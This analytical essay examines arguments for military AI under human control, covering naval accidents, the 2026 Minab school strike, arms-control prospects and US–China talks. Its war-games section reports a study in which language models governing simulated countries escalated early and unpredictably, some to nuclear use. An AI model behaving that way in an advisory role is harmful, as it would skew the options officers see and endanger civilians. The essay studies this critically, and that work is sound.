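In February 2026 Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its non-binding text, which affirmed human oversight and called for risk assessments and thorough testing. Hiebert describes the signatories as middle powers. The United States, China and Russia did not sign. China had endorsed the first summit's declaration in 2023 but not the second summit's in 2024, which the United States signed. The American refusal in 2026 makes it harder to claim that only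 America's rivals resist human control, although refusing to sign doesn't show that a country's forces have removed it.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon supports the same conclusion. Hiebert writes that relations broke down after the company refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The government wanted those limits removed.

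The dispute also points to a difference between the two systems. An American company can refuse a contract in public, a senator can demand an explanation, and Congress can write a rule into law. In China, no one outside the party can hold it to the promises in PLA Daily, and the party can change its position without announcing it. If Chinese commitments to human control are weaker than American ones, this is most likely because they are easier to drop. This argument supports Galdorisi and Tangredi's claim better than anything in their footnote.

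### Planning for what a rival may do

Galdorisi and Tangredi could fairly reply that they wrote only that China and Russia "may" accept less human control, which needs less proof than saying that they will. Military planners also have to prepare for what a rival might do. If the US Navy designed its defences on the assumption that a Chinese officer would approve every missile launch, and that turned out to be wrong, American crews might have far less time to react than they had trained for. If the Navy prepared for faster attacks that never came, it would have wasted some money. The first mistake is so much worse that even a fairly small chance of it justifies some preparation.

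The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side would gain from restraint but fears that the other will cheat. According to The Conversation, governments want responsible limits on military AI, but not ones that a less conscientious enemy could exploit.

This defence supports the cautious sentence in the 2021 paper, and it is fairly strong for Russia. It gives much less support to the book's claim that weaker restraint already makes rivals faster, because that claim needs evidence about what is happening now, which reviewers don't report.

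Rivals can apply the same reasoning to the United States. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 foresees AI agents doing everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it). A Chinese planner who read that could reasonably write that the Americans may not be as committed to keeping a human in the loop.

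## Fast adoption, human decisions and the risk of escalation

In the 2021 paper, Galdorisi and Tangredi give a second reason for urgency, which is that combat now often moves too fast for an unaided person to decide well. They suggest this may matter more than the rivalry. A frigate captain in 1812 often had hours or days to decide, while a captain today may have minutes or seconds. This reason would apply even if China and Russia had no AI, because ordinary missiles are already fast enough to cause the problem.

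### Accidents and the speed of combat

Galdorisi and Tangredi's evidence is a list of accidents, the worst of which involved the cruiser USS Vincennes. In July 1988, while Iranian gunboats were harassing the ship, her captain mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an aircraft descending to attack and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Galdorisi and Tangredi don't blame the decision-makers, who they say did their best with the tools they had. They argue that in every case, data that could have prevented the accident existed but did not reach the decision-maker in time or in a usable form.

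The Vincennes fits that description well. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had tracked the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending. A clearer display might have saved the passengers, though a crew expecting an attack can also misread a clear display.

The captain of the Vincennes had reason to expect an attack. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had fired two missiles into the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 Americans, after the Stark's captain assumed that neither side in the Iran–Iraq War would target an American ship. A tool that only sped up captains' decisions would have helped the Stark defend itself, but it would not have saved the airliner, because the captain of the Vincennes needed to decide more slowly.

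Some of the other accidents have little to do with the speed of combat. In 2001, during a demonstration for civilian guests, an American submarine surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel, killing nine people. In 2017 two destroyers collided with merchant ships. These accidents are arguments for better displays and better-designed bridges. The crucial piece of data is also easy to find after an accident. Galdorisi and Tangredi don't count the times when crews decided well, or when more automation would have made things worse.

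Galdorisi and Tangredi count the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 among bad decisions by people who lacked the right information. This is an awkward example, because the batteries were in automated mode and the shootdowns were at least as much an accident of automation.

### How a Triton drone would help

Their most detailed example is the MQ-4C Triton, a Navy surveillance drone that can fly for thirty hours. Today an operator has to watch its video, which mostly shows empty sea. With AI, the Triton would send video only when it detected a ship.

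The Triton could then sort the ships. A vessel that stays in a shipping lane, has filed a journey plan and broadcasts its identity through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) probably needs only a glance. If a vessel suddenly leaves the lane or broadcasts nothing, the Triton would alert the operator.

The drone also has to report without giving away the fleet's position. Before launch, the commander would decide how much risk of interception to accept. The Triton would assess the electronic environment and choose the channel that an enemy was least likely to intercept. If every channel was too risky, it would fly back towards the flagship and use line-of-sight radio, and might launch a smaller drone to carry the information.

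The commander on the flagship has to decide whether to advance, wait or retreat, and whether to scout elsewhere or call for help. If he wants to force an engagement, the software would offer several ways to do it, with the pros and cons of each, and he would make the choice himself.

This is a good use of AI, and according to Gerstell, the 2024 book treats a Triton working under human guidance as something like the ideal human-machine team. But a filter also determines what the operator doesn't see. An enemy ship that stayed in the shipping lane and broadcast a merchant ship's identity would look ordinary.

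Tangredi warned about this kind of trick in "Sun Tzu Versus AI", a prize-winning 2021 essay that the joint paper quotes in a footnote. He wrote that the advantage in decision-making will go to the side with "the most accurate, meaningful and deception-free data", rather than the side with the best AI. O'Flaherty reports that the 2024 book also recognises that an enemy can fool AI or starve it of data, and expects the problem to get worse in a large war that destroys many of the sensors. AI advice would therefore be least reliable when a commander most wants it quickly.

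### The limits they set

Galdorisi and Tangredi want the military to show that AI-enabled weapons will "First do no harm". This medical maxim can't apply literally to a weapon, so they presumably mean unintended harm. They also want the right amount of AI in the right place at the right time, so a drone that sorts video would have much more freedom than one that carries missiles. Before an armed drone fires, it must show an operator the arguments for and against firing, and a person must authorise the shot. A commander who hands a decision to a machine remains responsible for the result.

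They describe an armed drone watching a suspected terrorist while its operator waits for permission to strike. The software would prepare answers to the questions a senior officer is likely to ask:

- How confident is the system that this is the right person?
- Does that confidence come from his face, his voice, his behaviour or the people around him?
- Who else might the missile kill?
- What would happen if the operator waited?

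These are sensible questions, and putting them on the screen might prevent some bad strikes, but a confidence figure is unreliable if the data behind it are poor.

Galdorisi and Tangredi then write that such tools would free the operator from having to make real-time decisions under the stress of combat. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the passage, because if the operator no longer makes those decisions, either someone made them earlier or the machine makes them.

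### Machine-speed defence and less time for everyone

The same difficulty recurs throughout the paper. Galdorisi and Tangredi promise that "Military operators will always be in-the-loop", but they also endorse the Third Offset Strategy. One of its five building blocks is AI that responds "at the speed of light" to cyberattacks, electronic attacks and large missile raids, because people react too slowly. By their own definitions, a defence that must act before a person can decide has, at best, a human on the loop rather than in it.

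They could resolve this by saying that a captain gives permission in advance when he switches on the ship's automatic defences in a dangerous area. He limits them to incoming missiles and answers for what they do. Navies have used automatic guns this way for decades as a last defence against missiles. The rule is reasonable, but it doesn't keep a human "always in the loop", and it leaves open how much a captain may authorise in advance, which could range from shooting down missiles for ten minutes to hunting ships for a week.

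If both sides used AI to decide faster, neither would keep an advantage in speed, and both would have less time to discover that a radar contact was an airliner or that a launch was a malfunction. Galdorisi and Tangredi quote James Geurts, then the Navy's head of acquisition, who said that a force that used AI to decide faster than its adversary "will win every time", but that can't be true of both forces.

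Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group's report, that relying too heavily on AI in decisions could lead to unintended fighting and unpredictable escalation, with less time for diplomacy. They also expect AI to reduce some mistakes, for example by pausing an attack when it detects civilians. They are reasoning about what might happen and have not measured it, but the mechanism is plausible.

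Galdorisi and Tangredi cite an article on the Vincennes by Anthony Tingle, who had a better goal. He wrote that "Technology must create time for the commander". The Triton could do that by finding a suspicious ship earlier, as long as the commander used the extra minutes to check the ship rather than shoot sooner.

### A treaty they want but don't expect to work

The war scenarios in the 2024 book show how seriously Galdorisi and Tangredi take the danger. Gerstell reports that the opening scenario describes an AI-initiated Chinese missile attack, which succeeds in some versions and is stopped by defensive AI in others. The scenario is fiction and can't show how likely such an attack is. But in the scenario AI is both the cause of the war and the best protection against it, which explains why Galdorisi and Tangredi can fear military AI and still call for more of it.

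According to Gerstell, they would prefer to prevent such a war with a global treaty that limited first strikes by AI weapons and required human control over lethal ones. But they ask readers to accept that there will be no global consensus on AI and that arms control treaties "cannot effectively constrain AI". Gerstell calls the treaty laudable but unlikely, or at least a long way off.

Wanting a treaty is consistent with expecting it to fail, and there are good reasons for pessimism. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether a launcher's software needs an officer's approval to fire. A rule against AI-initiated first strikes would restrict a use rather than a technology, so nobody would have to count algorithms. But a violation would become visible only after the launch, and the victim still might not know whether AI or a person had ordered it. Still, "cannot" seems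 too strong, because even a rule that is hard to verify can influence what a military builds and how it trains its officers.

### Trusting the machine too much

Keeping a person in charge resolves the tension only if that person can disagree with the machine. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that a human in the loop can create "a false sense of security". The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. In a military setting, this could cause accidents or start an unintended conflict.

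More human control doesn't always make a system safer. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps his hands off the control stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely, but he is still responsible for the aircraft. Kahn favours military AI and thinks armed forces may manage automation bias better than companies do, since they can test systems thoroughly and control how people train on them.

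Kahn's essay does not measure how often officers in combat defer to bad advice. But if Kahn is right, the safeguard that Galdorisi and Tangredi depend on takes time to build, which complicates their argument about urgency.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a much harder test. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of less than a minute and a half per target. The average suggests how much checking there was to do, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a particular target, since many people work at once and planners can prepare fixed targets long before a war.

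On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), at least 123 of the dead were children.

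The causes of the strike are still in dispute. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan, also relaying Bloomberg, writes that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline singles out AI, although it is only one of the four causes listed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

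David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, the strike met the condition that Galdorisi and Tangredi emphasize most, but the children were still killed. Officers working from the same outdated intelligence without AI might have made the same mistake, or a slower process with more analysts might have caught it. Without the Pentagon's findings, it is hard to say how much the software was to blame.

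The attack shows that the speed argument has a limit. The school was a fixed target, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. No incoming missile forced anyone to approve the target quickly. Galdorisi and Tangredi could reply that Minab resembles the accidents on their list, because the right information didn't reach the person deciding. That may well be true, but this time the military was already using the kind of tool they recommend.

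### AI models in war games

War games can also test AI advice. In a 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five off-the-shelf language models in charge of imaginary countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each game had eight countries and lasted 14 simulated days. It began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict.

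All the models escalated early in every type of game, and none de-escalated as the game went on. Some escalated suddenly, even to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. The unpredictability may be the worst part for a commander, who can correct for advice that is always too aggressive but not for advice that is aggressive at random.

The choice of model also appears to matter. *Managing Escalation* describes other tests in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much less prone to escalate than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Models in those tests were at their most aggressive when playing the United States. All of these models are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that newer models reason in sophisticated ways in simulated nuclear crises, but a model could use that ability to make a better threat as easily as to find a compromise.

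Galdorisi and Tangredi want AI to list options for an officer, not a language model to run a country. The officer can reject a reckless option, but the games are still relevant to their proposal because an AI adviser that leans towards escalation affects which options the officer sees. An officer who trusts the adviser too much might never ask what it left out.

### Whether holding back would be safer

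The best reply to these concerns is that American restraint would not remove the danger. In a passage Gerstell quotes, Galdorisi and his co-author say, "We don't want to have to face an algorithm of Armageddon", but they also don't want other nations to use military AI to control Americans. Batch reports a similar point from the book, that a country can control its own use of AI but can't stop others from using it. If the United States gave up military AI, a Chinese system could still attack deliberately or by mistake, and American ships would have a weaker defence against it.

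Critics can answer that haste on one side encourages haste on the other. If Washington cuts testing because it fears that Beijing will, Beijing has a new reason to do the same. Both then face an opponent with less reliable machines. Galdorisi and Tangredi treat China as a threat the United States must respond to, but say little about how China might respond in turn.

The strength of each argument depends on the system. The reply works very well for a ship's last defence against missiles, which does little harm to anyone who isn't attacking the ship. It is much weaker for software that helps plan a large first strike, because a rival who feared such a strike might fire early, and faster American software would then have made war more likely. Galdorisi and Tangredi draw their most convincing examples from defence and surveillance, but they call for AI throughout the armed forces.

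### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have made some progress on human control without a treaty. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political commitment with no means of verification. It doesn't apply to conventional missiles, which an attack on ships in the Pacific would probably involve, and it doesn't prevent a leader from relying on AI for warnings or advice before deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

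Donald Trump and Xi went further at a summit in Washington in September 2026. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's State Council confirmed both steps but kept the term "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

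A channel like this could help after a malfunction if one side could quickly tell the other that it hadn't meant to attack. It would be less useful against missiles that arrive within minutes. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

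Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions", then made the much narrower statement that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

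Even so, it is more agreement than Galdorisi and Tangredi led readers to expect, and it covers conventional war, which the 2024 statement did not. But under Bessent's narrower version, a president could order a major operation and let machines choose its targets. The attack on Iran would have satisfied that rule, since people decided to start the war.
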